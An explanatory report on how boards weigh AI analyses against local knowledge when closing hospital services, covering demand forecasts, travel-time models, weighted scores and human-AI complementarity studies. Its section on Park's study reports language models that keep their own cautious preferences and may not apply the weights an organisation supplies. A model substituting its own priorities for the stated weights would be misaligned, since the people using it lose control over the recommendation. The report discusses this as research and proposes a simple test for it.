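# Human and AI judgement in high-stakes organisational decisions such as hospital service closures

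## What is decided when a hospital service closes, and where does AI come in?

A service closure ends a hospital service at one site, or moves it to another, whether or not the hospital stays open. The service may be a maternity unit, an emergency department or a single ward. Boards close services because too few patients come, they cannot recruit staff or the money has run out, and the people who lose the service often dispute which of these is the real reason. The papers a board reads before it votes can now include an AI analysis. This is a forecast, ranking, summary or recommendation that comes wholly or partly from a machine-learning system, which is software that derives its rules from data. Machine-learning systems include language models, which produce text in answer to instructions and are used in ChatGPT and similar products.

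A small American case has most of the usual features of a service closure. On 6 August 2026 the trustees of MaineHealth, which runs hospitals in Maine, voted to close the birthing unit at Lincoln Hospital in Damariscotta. The unit handled roughly 130 births a year, according to NHPR's *MaineHealth board votes to close Lincoln Hospital birthing unit* (2026), and managers had been unable to keep a stable staff. From 18 December births move to Mid Coast Hospital in Brunswick, while Lincoln continues to provide care before and after birth. The governor, legislators of both parties and a coalition of local mothers had all opposed the closure.

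In a research letter published in the medical journal JAMA on 8 October 2026, Calianos and colleagues tracked closures nationally, following 4,962 acute care hospitals through the American Hospital Association's annual survey. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Hospital closures outpace openings 2-to-1 Since 2010* that 432 hospitals closed and 216 opened between 2010 and 2025. Of those that closed, 315 shut completely and 117 stopped admitting inpatients but kept some outpatient services; the net loss was 24,399 beds, or 3.3% of the 2010 total, according to the news site Fakti.bg. Urban hospitals closed about as often as rural ones (9.1% against 8.3%).

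These counts depend heavily on what is counted as a closure. *Determinants of Rural Hospital Closures or Conversions in the United States*, from ASPE, the US health department's planning office, gives a quite different picture, with 8% of rural hospitals closing or converting since 2010 but only 3.5% of urban ones. The Lincoln unit would not appear in the JAMA count, because the hospital around it stays open. Maternity closures have to be counted separately. OPQIC's *Obstetric Care Access at Rural and Urban Hospitals in the United States*, a summary of another JAMA letter, reports that 537 hospitals lost obstetrics between 2010 and 2022 and 138 gained it.

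### From the case for change to the aftermath

England's National Health Service (NHS) has the more formal procedure. NHS England and Improvement's *Major Service Change Interactive Handbook* (2022) lists the steps in order: a case for change, an options appraisal, a business case, public consultation, a decision, implementation, and a check on whether the promised benefits arrived. It also warns that planning is rarely linear.

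Managers and senior clinicians make the case for change, either at the hospital or at the commissioner, the public body that plans and pays for local care. They argue that the present arrangement cannot continue. WTOP News' *MaineHealth will close Lincoln Hospital's labor and delivery unit in December* (2026) quotes the health system's statement that management could find no staffing model for safe, reliable care over the long term. At Watsonville Community Hospital in California, which delivered 764 babies in 2024, the argument is financial. Staff estimate that the maternity and newborn intensive care units lose about $10 million a year, as Good Times' *Watsonville Hospital Maternity Services Face Closure* (2026) reports. One hospital has nearly six times as many births as the other and both may lose their units, so no fixed number of births determines whether a unit closes. There is a similar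 dispute in England, where Lister (2026), in *NHS leaders sound a premature retreat on maternity care*, a comment piece for a campaigning website, attacks NHS leaders for wanting to shut small rural units and have women travel.

Next the planning team, often with outside consultants, draws up a list of options. This step probably deserves more attention than it gets, since an option missing from the list cannot be chosen. The options appraisal then compares the options formally, usually by scoring each against weighted criteria. In the United States the procedure can be much looser. Advisory Board's *Leading service rationalization decisions*, a consultancy's guide for hospital executives, suggests that each member of the leadership team rank the options for feasibility and impact, and that the team then average the ranks and plot them on a chart. The consultants also advise leaders to show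 colleagues only the most relevant data and keep the rest for questions. That may well improve the meeting, but it lets the people proposing a change select the data that voters are shown.

In England, a regional team of NHS England must review the business case before any consultation can start, as Carnall Farrar's *NHSE Pre Consultation Business Case Checklist* (2025) explains. The commissioner then consults patients, staff and residents on the proposal (a later section covers the legal duties). Local councillors on a health scrutiny committee also examine it. According to *Learning from reviews of proposals for NHS service change*, both sides try to settle their differences locally before anyone asks the Secretary of State to intervene. The United States has no national equivalent. Alan Sager, a professor of health policy at Boston University, complains that nobody in state government,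 the public insurance programmes or the private insurers is accountable for working out where hospitals are needed. Some states do require notice. Maine, for instance, requires 120 days' notice before a hospital ends its labour and delivery services.

One or more boards usually make the decision. At Lincoln the local board voted first, followed by a regional board and finally the trustees, according to the campaigners' account in Boothbay Register's *MaineHealth/Lincoln Hospital Board votes to close Miles Hospital's Labor & Delivery unit* (2026). Watsonville's board has sent its notice to the state but must vote again before anything closes. In Scotland a minister can make the final decision. Stewart (2019), in *A sociology of public responses to hospital change and closure*, studied a plan to replace two rural hospitals with a new one, which the minister approved, and a plan to close a city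 hospital, which ministers refused twice.

Sometimes the closure comes before most of this. Nation.Cymru's *Hospital beds move made permanent* (2026) reports that Swansea Bay health board in Wales moved 30 beds out of Gorseinon Hospital in autumn 2025 because of safety concerns, ran a public engagement exercise a year later, and made the move permanent in November 2026.

### Three attempts in the English NHS

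In *Is the end in sight?*, Williams, Harlock and colleagues (2021) followed three attempts to decommission services (the NHS word for withdrawing or reducing them) between 2014 and 2016, through 49 interviews and 14 observed meetings. Only one succeeded.

The most ambitious plan was to concentrate intensive burn care for children in fewer hospitals nationally. Severe burns had become rarer, and a team that seldom treats them loses its skill. A group of burns specialists and other interested parties prepared the options, using national standards that some hospitals did not meet. One consultant in the group replied that, strictly speaking, the standards barred him or her from managing even a tiny burn on a hand, yet the healing times, complication rates and patient satisfaction were as good as those of colleagues in services that met every standard. The consultant was claiming local knowledge,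 meaning things that staff, patients and residents know about a place but that are missing from the data the analysis used. The consultant also had a service to defend, and with so few patients and so little independent research, the group had no good way to settle the claim. The plan had a target date of March 2015 but had stalled by May 2016. A consultant at one threatened hospital still had reports from the 1990s that proposed much the same thing.

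The emergency care plan was local but very broad. A commissioner for about 600,000 people wanted to centralise emergency care on a single site. It had allowed 12 weeks for review and consultation, but the process grew to 18 months and involved two outside consultancies, one for expert advice and one for communications and public engagement. The planners offered three options: a new hospital or centralisation at either of two existing ones. Local hospitals accepted that something had to change until the details made clear who would lose. By June 2016 this plan had also stalled, and nobody could force it on an unwilling hospital.

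A charity's home support service for people at the end of life, which the NHS had funded since 2009, did close. The commissioner's review team collected outcome data, made its own estimates of cost per patient and surveyed users and family doctors. It found that the service had missed its target for reducing hospital admissions, overlapped with other services and looked after many people who were not near death. Users, carers and some doctors still liked it. A commissioner admitted that the team could not say what effect the closure would have, "other than wait and see what happens after six months". The charity chose not to fight the decision, but worries about where patients would go instead then delayed the closure.

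The plan with the least evidence went ahead, and the two with the most did not. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to political vulnerability. The hospitals were established institutions with allies, while the charity was an outside contractor whose contract was expiring. But the charity's service was also much smaller, and three cases chosen to be dissimilar are not enough to separate the effect of size from that of political vulnerability. AI forecasts and reports would have made the evidence for the emergency care plan easier to produce, but they would not have given the planners any more power to overrule a hospital. AI may pose a greater danger in decisions about services like the charity's, where a limited analysis was enough and few people objected.

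### Where an AI analysis enters

Three kinds of AI analysis fit on this path, at different points.

Prediction is mostly relevant to the case for change. A system learns from past records how, for example, the age of a district's population relates to later births, and extrapolates. For a unit like Lincoln's, planners might want to predict the number of births in 2035, admissions next winter, or how long an ambulance would take to reach Brunswick on a January night. ASPE's researchers built a statistical model (such models need not involve machine learning) on national data from 2012 to 2023, and found that low occupancy, for-profit ownership and nearness to an urban county predict that a rural hospital will close or convert. These findings describe which hospitals close, and a board cannot infer from a hospital's for-profit ownership whether its patients could manage without it.

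Ranking and optimisation come in when the options are listed and appraised. Suppose a region has 20 maternity units and can staff only 12. There are 125,970 ways to choose the 12, far too many for a committee to compare. A computer can search them for, for example, the set with the lowest total travel time that still has enough beds. The search is ordinary mathematics, but it counts as an AI analysis when a machine-learning system supplied the forecasts it uses. Somebody has to choose what the program minimises, and minimising total travel time can leave a few remote villages with a very long drive.

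Language models can be used wherever a closure decision involves writing documents or reading large amounts of text. They can draft the case for change or the business case, and they can sort several thousand consultation responses into themes. The well-known example of drafting gone wrong is a school closure report in Tromsø, Norway, which cited works that did not exist and is discussed in a later section. Summaries can fail in ways that are harder to notice. If 900 residents complain about travel and one of them mentions that the only bridge floods every spring, a summary headed "concerns about travel" may be accurate but leave out the flooding.

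A person eventually signs off on each of these decisions. A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. A board vote on a closure doesn't guarantee this, because a planner may have used an AI forecast three documents earlier to drop an option that the board never saw.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. If a midwife has told the board about the floods and the board still follows a forecast that assumes the bridge is open, that may well be automation bias. Following the forecast would also be a mistake if nobody involved knew about the floods, but it would not be automation bias, because the evidence against the forecast was not available to them.

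### What health managers do with AI

The best recent summary is the systematic review *Transformative promise and implementation challenges* (Hirsikorpi, Hammarén and colleagues, 2026). It covers 16 studies from 10 countries, found by searching five databases in January 2025. Nine in ten of the 1,099 participants were managers. Managers described AI as helpful for recruitment, workflow, resource allocation, risk warnings and routine administration. They worried about bias, opaque data and losing control over decisions, and they wanted people to make the decisions, with AI supporting their judgement.

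The review by Hirsikorpi and colleagues provides little evidence about closures. The researchers collected perceptions and experiences and did not measure outcomes. Nursing managers made up 64% of the participants. Only 6%, about 65 people, were senior managers, who take closure proposals to a board. All 16 studies appeared between 2021 and 2024, so they reveal little about the language models now in use. None of the review's five themes concerns closing or moving a service, and demand forecasting, the use nearest to a closure decision, is listed among the topics for future research. The introduction's claim that AI can reveal cause and effect by combining patient records, staffing levels and adverse events is questionable, because combining records shows only associations. Whether low staffing caused the adverse events is a separate question, and a closure decision usually depends on the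 answer.

The review therefore gives no basis for saying how often boards considering a closure have received an AI analysis. News reports of board votes do not help much, because journalists have little reason to ask how the hospital produced its birth forecast.

### Why a closure is unlike a diagnosis

Much of what researchers know about people working with AI comes from tasks such as reading scans. Deciding whether to close a hospital service differs from these tasks in ways that limit which findings apply.

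Closures are rare. The JAMA count comes to fewer than 30 hospital closures a year in the United States, and a board member may vote on two or three in a career, which is hardly enough to learn when to trust a forecast. A diagnostic system, by contrast, can process thousands of scans for which doctors later learn the right answer. Closures are also hard to undo, because staff find other jobs and equipment goes elsewhere. Even temporary measures tend to last. Watsonville suspended newborn intensive care in July for lack of staff, and the closure plan would make the suspension permanent.

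Unlike a wrong diagnosis, which harms one patient, a closure affects a whole district, and it affects some residents more than others. When a unit moves to the next town, for example, a woman without a car loses more than a woman with one. The American College of Surgeons (2025) reported that surgical hospitals that closed were more than twice as likely as those that stayed open to be in areas of high poverty and social vulnerability. The Gilmer Mirror's *Urban, rural hospitals closing at similar rates, study finds* (2026), which covers the JAMA letter, similarly reports that closures fell most on counties with more poverty or less access to transport.

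The decision also depends on values. Facts can settle whether a patient has a tumour, but not how many extra minutes in an ambulance a better-staffed unit is worth. People also value hospitals for more than treatment. Stewart interviewed 44 members of the public and argues that local hospitals help to hold communities together. One of the hospitals she studied was built by public subscription in the 1910s, and residents later raised money for an extension. Someone who thinks this should count for little against patient safety is also making a value judgement, which can't be derived from a forecast of admissions.

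Finally, the results come late, if they come at all. Once the Lincoln unit has closed, nobody can observe the births that would have taken place there, so the decision can only be judged by comparison with other places or earlier years. Such comparisons are weak. AJMC (2026) reported on a study of cancer surgery in American hospitals that later closed. The researchers had insurance records that did not give the stage of the cancer, could not rule out other differences between the patients, and could draw no conclusion about causes. A board that trusts a faulty forecast may therefore never find out, whereas a radiologist who trusts a faulty system will probably hear about it from the pathologist.

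## What does an analysis of a closure calculate, and what does it leave out?

A board seldom learns afterwards whether a closure analysis was right, so it has to examine the analysis before it votes. Most closure analyses combine some of four calculations: a demand forecast, an estimate of travel times, a comparison of results between hospitals, and a weighted score. Planners made these calculations long before language models existed, and some of the best-documented disputes date from then. Machine learning may improve the forecasts, but an AI analysis will tend to have the same gaps because it uses much the same records.

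### Demand forecasts and spare capacity

A simple forecast of births multiplies three numbers: the number of women of childbearing age in the district, their yearly birth rate, and the share of those births that take place at the local unit. With 4,000 women, 50 births per 1,000 women and a share of 65%, the forecast is 130 births a year. A machine-learning system can use many more variables, but it still learns from data on past years, and the share depends on how managers ran the unit in those years. If the unit often shuts at weekends because it has no midwives, women book elsewhere. If the share falls to 50% as a result, the forecast falls to 100 births, and managers can cite low demand even though their failure to staff the unit caused the drop.

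Forecasters also have to estimate whether other hospitals can take the displaced patients. Counting empty beds is easy, but it overstates spare capacity if there aren't enough nurses to staff them.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, tried to answer both questions for almost the whole country. A 2018 law required it to assess its capacity and recommend changes to an independent commission, which would hold public hearings and advise the President. Between December 2018 and January 2022, VA staff and contractors assessed 96 "markets", each a group of neighbouring counties.

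Most of the public information about their method comes from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. According to GAO's *Incomplete Information Hinders Usefulness of Market Assessments for VA Facility Realignment* (2022), the teams drew on more than 60 data sources. Most were VA's own databases, with records from fiscal year 2018 or earlier, though VA later updated some of the critical figures. A VA model projected how many veterans would enrol, how much care they would use and what each unit of care would cost. Local and regional officials then repeated samples of the data searches and reported 1,132 discrepancies and other issues, of which 475 led to changes. Reviewers in at least three markets thought the demand projections were wrong because they left out patients from beyond the market's boundary. VA kept the projections and asked two of the three to send their information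 separately, as a supplement. (Whether combining such local estimates with a forecast makes it more accurate is a question for the next section.)

The larger gap was in VA's information about capacity outside the department. VA can pay private doctors and hospitals to treat veterans, and some of its proposals relied on them to replace services it would end. VA had figures for the number of specialists in each market, but GAO found that it lacked complete information on whether outside providers could see veterans promptly. None of the more than 1,800 interviews the teams held during their site visits was with an outside provider. Their projections of demand for outside care included only four months of data from a new scheme that had made more veterans eligible for it. GAO suggested surveying a sample of outside providers about their capacity.

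VA published 1,433 recommendations in March 2022. GAO's *Improved Data, Planning, and Communication Needed for Infrastructure Modernization and Realignment* (2023) reports that the department wanted to close 157 of the 1,257 facilities it had reviewed and open 164 new ones, a net gain of seven. That total doesn't show that closures made up a much larger share of the changes VA proposed for existing rural facilities (58 of 97, or 60%) than for urban ones (95 of 274, or 35%). These percentages are shares of the proposed changes, not of all rural or urban facilities.

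The department's officials had a reasonable defence. They estimated that the plan would put about 265,000 more rural veterans within an hour of specialist care, and they pointed to the danger to patients from surgeons who operate rarely. VA also proposed replacements for some of the facilities it would close. In Georgia, for example, it planned to close several clinics and open a medical centre that would take over outpatient services. But living within an hour of a clinic doesn't guarantee an appointment there, and GAO cited VA's waiting times as an example of data whose accuracy the department had been unable to evaluate.

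VA's data were already old, but it mostly kept using them because it considered figures from the pandemic too distorted for planning. It had a point, since a forecast that treats 2020 as a normal year would be worse. Still, the trade newspaper U.S. Medicine reports that the VA Secretary, Denis McDonough, asked outside experts to check the data, who judged them "not up to speed in light of the pandemic". The law's deadline left him little time to respond.

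In June 2022 twelve senators from both parties said in a statement published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee that they opposed going ahead with the commission. It never formed. A campaign group, Concerned Veterans for America, told PBS that the decision was short-sighted and would trap veterans in an outdated system, while McDonough said, according to Federal News Network, that modernisation would continue anyway. The senators said they objected because the plan would put veterans at a disadvantage, so the case doesn't show that bad data stopped the plan. The auditors found that VA had no good way to tell whether outside providers could cope, but they didn't show that any particular closure was a mistake.

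### Travel times

A travel-time model estimates how long people will wait for help, or take to reach it, after a site closes. One of the earliest large examples concerned fire stations. The New York City Fire Department worked with the New York City-Rand Institute, a research body, from 1968, when demand for the department's services was rising steeply. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes a model that uses only four inputs for a region: its area, the number of fire companies (crews with their engines) based there, the rate of alarms, and the total time companies spend on each alarm.

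The reasoning behind this kind of model is simple. Multiplying the alarm rate by the time per alarm gives the average number of companies that are busy. The rest are free, and if they are spread fairly evenly, the distance to the nearest one grows with the square root of the area each has to cover:

average distance ≈ c × √(A ÷ (N − b))

Here A is the area, N the number of companies, b the average number busy, and c a constant that depends on the street layout. Suppose a district has 16 companies and 4 are busy on average, which leaves 12 free. Closing three leaves 9 free, and the average distance rises by about 15%. If fires then double, 8 companies are busy and 5 are free, and the average distance is about 55% greater than before the closure. An analysis based on last year's alarms can therefore underestimate the effect of a closure if alarms increase.

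Travel time is also a proxy, a quantity that analysts measure because they can't easily measure the one that matters. Fire departments, for example, can't compare deployment plans by deaths alone, because deaths in fires are too rare. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses this problem and describes a computer simulation for comparing such plans. Using response time instead is sensible, but it doesn't show how much harm an extra minute does, which can't be the same for every building. Hospital planners face the same difficulty when they measure minutes in an ambulance instead of survival.

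According to UFOA, the fire officers' union, the researchers looked for areas with "favorable response times" where a company could close and response would remain at least as good as in other areas of the same hazard. This rule has some appeal as a principle of fairness between areas. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, a paper from the project, records that the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven in November 1972. In the areas with the most fires, the city also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious. According to RAND, the closures and moves were based partly on the travel-time analysis.

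In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Wallace and Wallace (2017) blame the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx in the 1970s largely on the institute's recommendations, which they regard as pseudoscience. *The Bronx*, a web article by Segregation by Design that offers little support for its claims, adds that the data were few and biased, that the analysts ignored the river between Harlem and the Bronx, and that officials used the work selectively to justify closures. If the analysts did ignore the river, they made an elementary error that any firefighter in Harlem could have corrected.

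The modellers rejected the criticism in a 1980 reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They complained that the Wallaces had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years and were not really criticising the paper they claimed to address. Green and Kolesar later counted emergency-service models as a success for their field, noting that agencies had put a large fraction of them into use, especially in New York. But Kolesar had helped to build the New York models, and the fact that an agency used a model does not prove that it did any good.

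The causal claim against the models is also hard to establish. Demand was already rising sharply before November 1972, so a rise in fires afterwards doesn't by itself show that the closures were to blame. The six companies were only 1.6% of the total, although losing one could greatly affect the streets around it.

That last point applies to any average. Suppose a maternity unit closes and 90 of its 100 patients travel 5 minutes longer, while the other 10, who live on the far side, travel an hour longer. The average increase of 10.5 minutes sounds tolerable, but it matches no patient's actual increase. A board should ask for the mean, the longest journeys and the journeys of people without cars. An ambulance analysis in Dorset, England, led to a court case, which a later section covers.

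### Comparing volumes and results

Planners often argue that patients do better in a larger unit because its staff see more cases. This is hard to check by comparing outcomes, because a small unit has so few cases. If a complication affects one birth in 500, a unit with 130 births a year would average 1.3 cases in five years. By chance alone, it would have about a 27% chance of having none in that time and a 14% chance of having three or more, so neither a clean record nor a bad one is strong evidence of how good its care is.

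Because results are so noisy, planners tend to rely on volume, the number of patients or procedures. Japan's health ministry did something similar on a national scale when it applied uniform criteria to data on each hospital's medical work. On 26 September 2019 it named 424 public hospitals that it thought should discuss consolidation or realignment. According to Jiji Press' *Health Ministry Names 424 Public Hospitals to Urge Reform*, the aim was to hold down medical costs before the number of people aged 75 or older rose sharply around fiscal 2025.

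The case for the list had some merit. *Reorganizing Public Hospitals to Better Meet Community Needs* explains that many Japanese hospitals say they can handle cancer, emergencies, births and surgery. The listed hospitals, however, had relatively little demand for advanced procedures. Japan also had reason to worry about whether its public health insurance could last. Procedure counts are decent evidence of whether a hospital does the advanced work it claims to do.

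They are much poorer evidence on whether a town can manage without its hospital. Jichiroren's *Local collaboration develops to protect public medical services*, from a union of local government workers, reports that mayors and other municipal heads attacked the plan, and says the criteria took no account of local circumstances. Japan Press Weekly (2019), a news service sympathetic to the Japanese Communist Party, gave the example of Okutama Hospital, in a mountain town on the edge of Tokyo, which provides care day and night, including home nursing for people who have trouble reaching a hospital. Japan Press Weekly's *Welfare Ministry’s cutback list includes designated infectious disease medical institutions* (2020) reports that months later, as the coronavirus was spreading, a Communist member of parliament pointed out that 53 of the 424 hospitals were designated to treat specified infectious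 diseases. These sources are partisan, but the ministry could easily have checked the number 53. A ward for infectious diseases may be nearly empty in most years, so a count of last year's patients gives it almost no value.

Supporters could reply that the list did not order any hospital to close. Realignment might mean fewer beds or a different mix of services, and the decision still had to go through local discussion. Arab News Japan's *Japan Govt Asks Prefectures to Mull Public Hospital Mergers* (2020) reports that in January 2020 the ministry formally asked the prefectures, Japan's regional governments, to hold those discussions, and removed seven hospitals from the list, less than 2% of the names. The ministry probably underestimated how much effect a published list can have by itself, even with little legal force.

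One reason is that staff read these lists too. A young doctor who learns that the government doubts her hospital's future has good reason to apply elsewhere, and after a firm closure announcement all staff do. Those who can find work most easily tend to leave first. A unit that was expected to stay safe until its closing date can then become unsafe months earlier, and managers have to close it in a hurry. An analysis that uses last year's staffing for the transition period leaves out this risk.

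A study of hip replacements in England compares results much better. Santos's *Patient welfare implications of hospital closures* summarises the study, in which a University of York team used data on almost 180,000 patients. The team measured quality by patients' own reports of pain and function, emergency readmissions, repeat surgery within a year, and deaths within 30 days. They then simulated closing the hospitals that did worst on each measure and modelled where the patients would go.

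Average quality generally rose because patients moved to better hospitals, but they had to travel further. The increase was between 2 and 7.6 km for urban patients and sometimes more than 23 km for rural patients. The analysis also expressed gains and losses in a single unit, distance. In the worst rural case, the net loss to patients was equivalent to more than 10 km of extra travel, even after counting any improvement in quality. Closing hospitals with high mortality tended to improve care, but closing those with many repeat operations did not clearly do so, which means the choice of measure also mattered.

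This is a good analysis of a well-chosen question. The team used several outcomes instead of one proxy and reported rural patients separately, so the average doesn't hide them. The analysis concerns planned surgery, for which a patient can compare hospitals and wait. A board should not use these distances to judge a maternity closure, because a woman in labour can't do either. Santos also warns that waiting times may rise if the remaining hospitals lack space, that some patients may give up seeking care, and that staff elsewhere may face heavier workloads.

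### The weighted score

In the options appraisal, planners have to compare better care, longer journeys and lower costs. They usually multiply each option's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and add up the results. Here is an invented example for a maternity unit, with scores out of 10.

| Option | Quality (40%) | Affordability (40%) | Access (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
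| Keep the unit open | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Centralise | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.6 |

Centralising wins by 1.2 points, but the result depends on the weight given to access. If that weight is w, and quality and affordability share the rest equally, keeping the unit open scores 4.5 + 4.5w and centralising scores 7.5 − 4.5w. The two are level at 6.0 when w is one third, and keeping the unit open wins when w is higher. With weights of 30:30:40, for instance, it wins by 6.3 to 5.7.

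Changing the weights can change the result even when the facts about the hospital stay the same. More data on births and a better model could make the individual scores more accurate, but they can't determine whether access deserves a weight of 20% or 40%. That is a value judgement that a person has to make. The timing also matters, because someone who has already seen the scores can, without lying, choose the weights that produce the result they want.

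The scores contain judgements too. Another panel might agree on the facts and on the principle of weighting, but reserve a 3 for terrible journeys and give centralisation a 6 for access. Keeping the unit open would then win only if access carried more than half the weight. So the weight means little until the panel has said what the top and bottom of each scale represent. The 8 for quality also depends on the receiving hospital having the beds and midwives to deliver it. If it doesn't, and quality there falls to 5, the original comparison is a tie.

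The law firm Blake Morgan argues that AI could make decisions like this more transparent. In a comment on the NHS's 10 Year Health Plan, the firm suggests telling an AI system how to weight quality, affordability and equity, perhaps 40:40:20, and asking it for reasoned recommendations. The firm says human reasoning often depends on tacit knowledge and undisclosed criteria, which should matter less when the system has defined goals. It borrows the phrase "cognitive unpacking" for this process. Decision-makers would still appraise the recommendation critically and, if they found it valid, use it as a "good anchor" for their debate.

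Part of the firm's argument is persuasive. By its count, English NHS commissioners must consider at least 15 statutory criteria when they design services, and nobody can weigh that many seriously. If the weights were equal, each criterion would get less than 7%. The firm also notes that courts generally defer to decision-makers on weights, provided they have taken every required criterion into account. This deference strengthens the case for publishing the weights so that residents can examine them.

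But the benefit comes from writing the weights down, which doesn't require AI. A spreadsheet can multiply three scores by three weights, and anyone can check it. An AI system might quickly show how the result changes under 50 different sets of weights, though that too is ordinary arithmetic. Reducing the influence of tacit knowledge, as the firm hopes to do, could remove some prejudice, but it could also remove local knowledge, such as a midwife's memory of which road floods. A first proposal tends to pull later judgements towards it whether or not it is right (anchoring), so its usefulness as an anchor depends on how good the earlier appraisal was.

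There is a further assumption in the argument, which is that a language model will actually apply the weights it receives.

### Limits on what a language model will recommend

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its vendor trains it further to follow instructions and to respect values such as safety and honesty. Training a model to respect such values is called alignment. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that alignment restricts the recommendations an organisation can get. The feasible set is the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce, however the organisation words its request.

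Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas with two defensible options each. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can carry on and monitor it or halt production to find the cause. Halting production fits the values vendors train for. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms, and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from a financial crisis and from competitors. A reversal meant that a model that mostly gave the cautious answer in neutral terms mostly gave the other answer under pressure.

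When the dilemmas were worded neutrally, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the cautious answer every time. Under pressure, the OpenAI model reversed its answer in 15 of 60 cases and Claude in 1 of 60. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reversed in 20 of 30 eligible cases before the further training and in 5 of 57 after it. None of the three fully trained models reversed in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

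The theory behind the test treats each model as having a limited budget for moving away from its usual answers. Park measures the movement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model normally gives the cautious answer with probability p, the smallest budget that could bring it to an even split is

½ × ln(1 ÷ (4p(1 − p)))

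This is 0.51 when p is 90% and 2.76 when p is 99.9%, so a strong default is much harder to overturn than a moderate one. But nobody outside the vendor can observe the actual budget, so the formula gives a necessary condition, and a hospital can't use it to work out exactly which recommendations are out of reach.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The untrained Llama chose the cautious option 49% of the time on average, which may reflect openness to either option, but a small model answering more or less at random would produce the same result. A small shift is also enough to reverse the majority choice of a model that starts near 50%. The further training also taught Llama to follow instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the vendor's values. The claim that commercial models are at least as rigid as the trained Llama fits Claude but not the OpenAI model, which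 reversed more often. Both commercial models were among the smaller ones in their vendors' ranges.

A low reversal rate isn't obviously bad, either. A model that keeps recommending a halt to food production after hearing about shareholder returns may be giving good advice. The finding matters more where reasonable people disagree about priorities, and Park's other experiment is closer to a closure decision in that respect. In it, the two Llama versions ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, one of which was relocating a facility. After the further training, the share of answers that put shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The priorities were about as unequal as before, but different groups benefited. The change for communities, the group most like the residents around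 a hospital, was not statistically significant.

Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem and that choosing a vendor is partly a choice of values. The experiments don't quite establish this for closures, because the prompts were deliberately simple and none gave the model numerical weights or concerned a hospital. In a closure, each side also has a safety argument. A maternity unit can't find enough midwives, for example, but closing it would mean a long drive for women in labour. A model with a strong preference for safety might therefore recommend either option, depending on which danger the planner describes first.

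Before relying on a model's recommendation, a hospital can at least run a simple test of whether it follows the stated weights. In the maternity example, the recommendation should change when the weight on access passes one third. A planner can give the model the same scores many times with access weighted at 20%, then many times at 50%, and compare the recommendations. If they stay the same, the model is not basing its recommendation on the weights in the board paper.

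## When does local knowledge improve on an AI analysis?

To improve on an AI analysis, a person has to know something relevant that is missing from the AI's data and give it the right weight. The person and the AI together can then do better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. People who work in a district nearly always know something that isn't in the data. Giving it the right weight is harder, partly because much of what they believe about a service comes from the same records the analysts used.

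### What experiments have found

The main evidence comes from experiments that score people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size measures how much difference the combination made. It is expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

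People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the studies, participants classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 90% of the time. In the same set-up with an equally accurate AI, participants looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it makes sense, because someone who is barely better than chance at spotting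 fake reviews has little basis for correcting the AI.

Despite the negative average, combining its members' judgement with the AI forecast may still be a board's best choice, even if the combination is slightly less accurate than the better of the two alone. The researchers knew which was better because they had measured both, but a board doesn't know whether its own judgement or the forecast is more accurate for its particular district.

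These experiments mostly tested older systems on tasks such as classifying images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later synthesis by the same team, covers generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but that finding is exploratory.

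AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the two syntheses have almost no studies in common, which makes their shared pattern more convincing.

### Weighing a model against an ambulance lead

Suppose a maternity unit may close, and a travel-time model puts the added journey at 18 minutes with a standard error of 4, which means that it is typically wrong by about 4 minutes. The ambulance lead, who runs the crews in the district, says 30 minutes, with a standard error of 6. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives the lead's estimate a weight of

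(σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H)

and the model's estimate the rest. Here σ_A is the model's standard error, σ_H is the lead's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

If the errors are independent, the lead's estimate gets a weight of 16 ÷ 52, or 0.31, and the model's gets 0.69. The combined estimate is 21.7 minutes, with a standard error of 3.3. This is better than either estimate alone, even though the lead is less accurate than the model, because independent errors partly cancel out.

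However, the errors are unlikely to be independent if the lead's impression comes partly from the ambulance records that went into the model. The table gives the best weight for three levels of correlation between the errors. The last column gives the standard error if the board assumes independence and uses a weight of 0.31 in all three cases.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the lead | Combined estimate (minutes) | Standard error with best weight | Standard error with weight of 0.31 |
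|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
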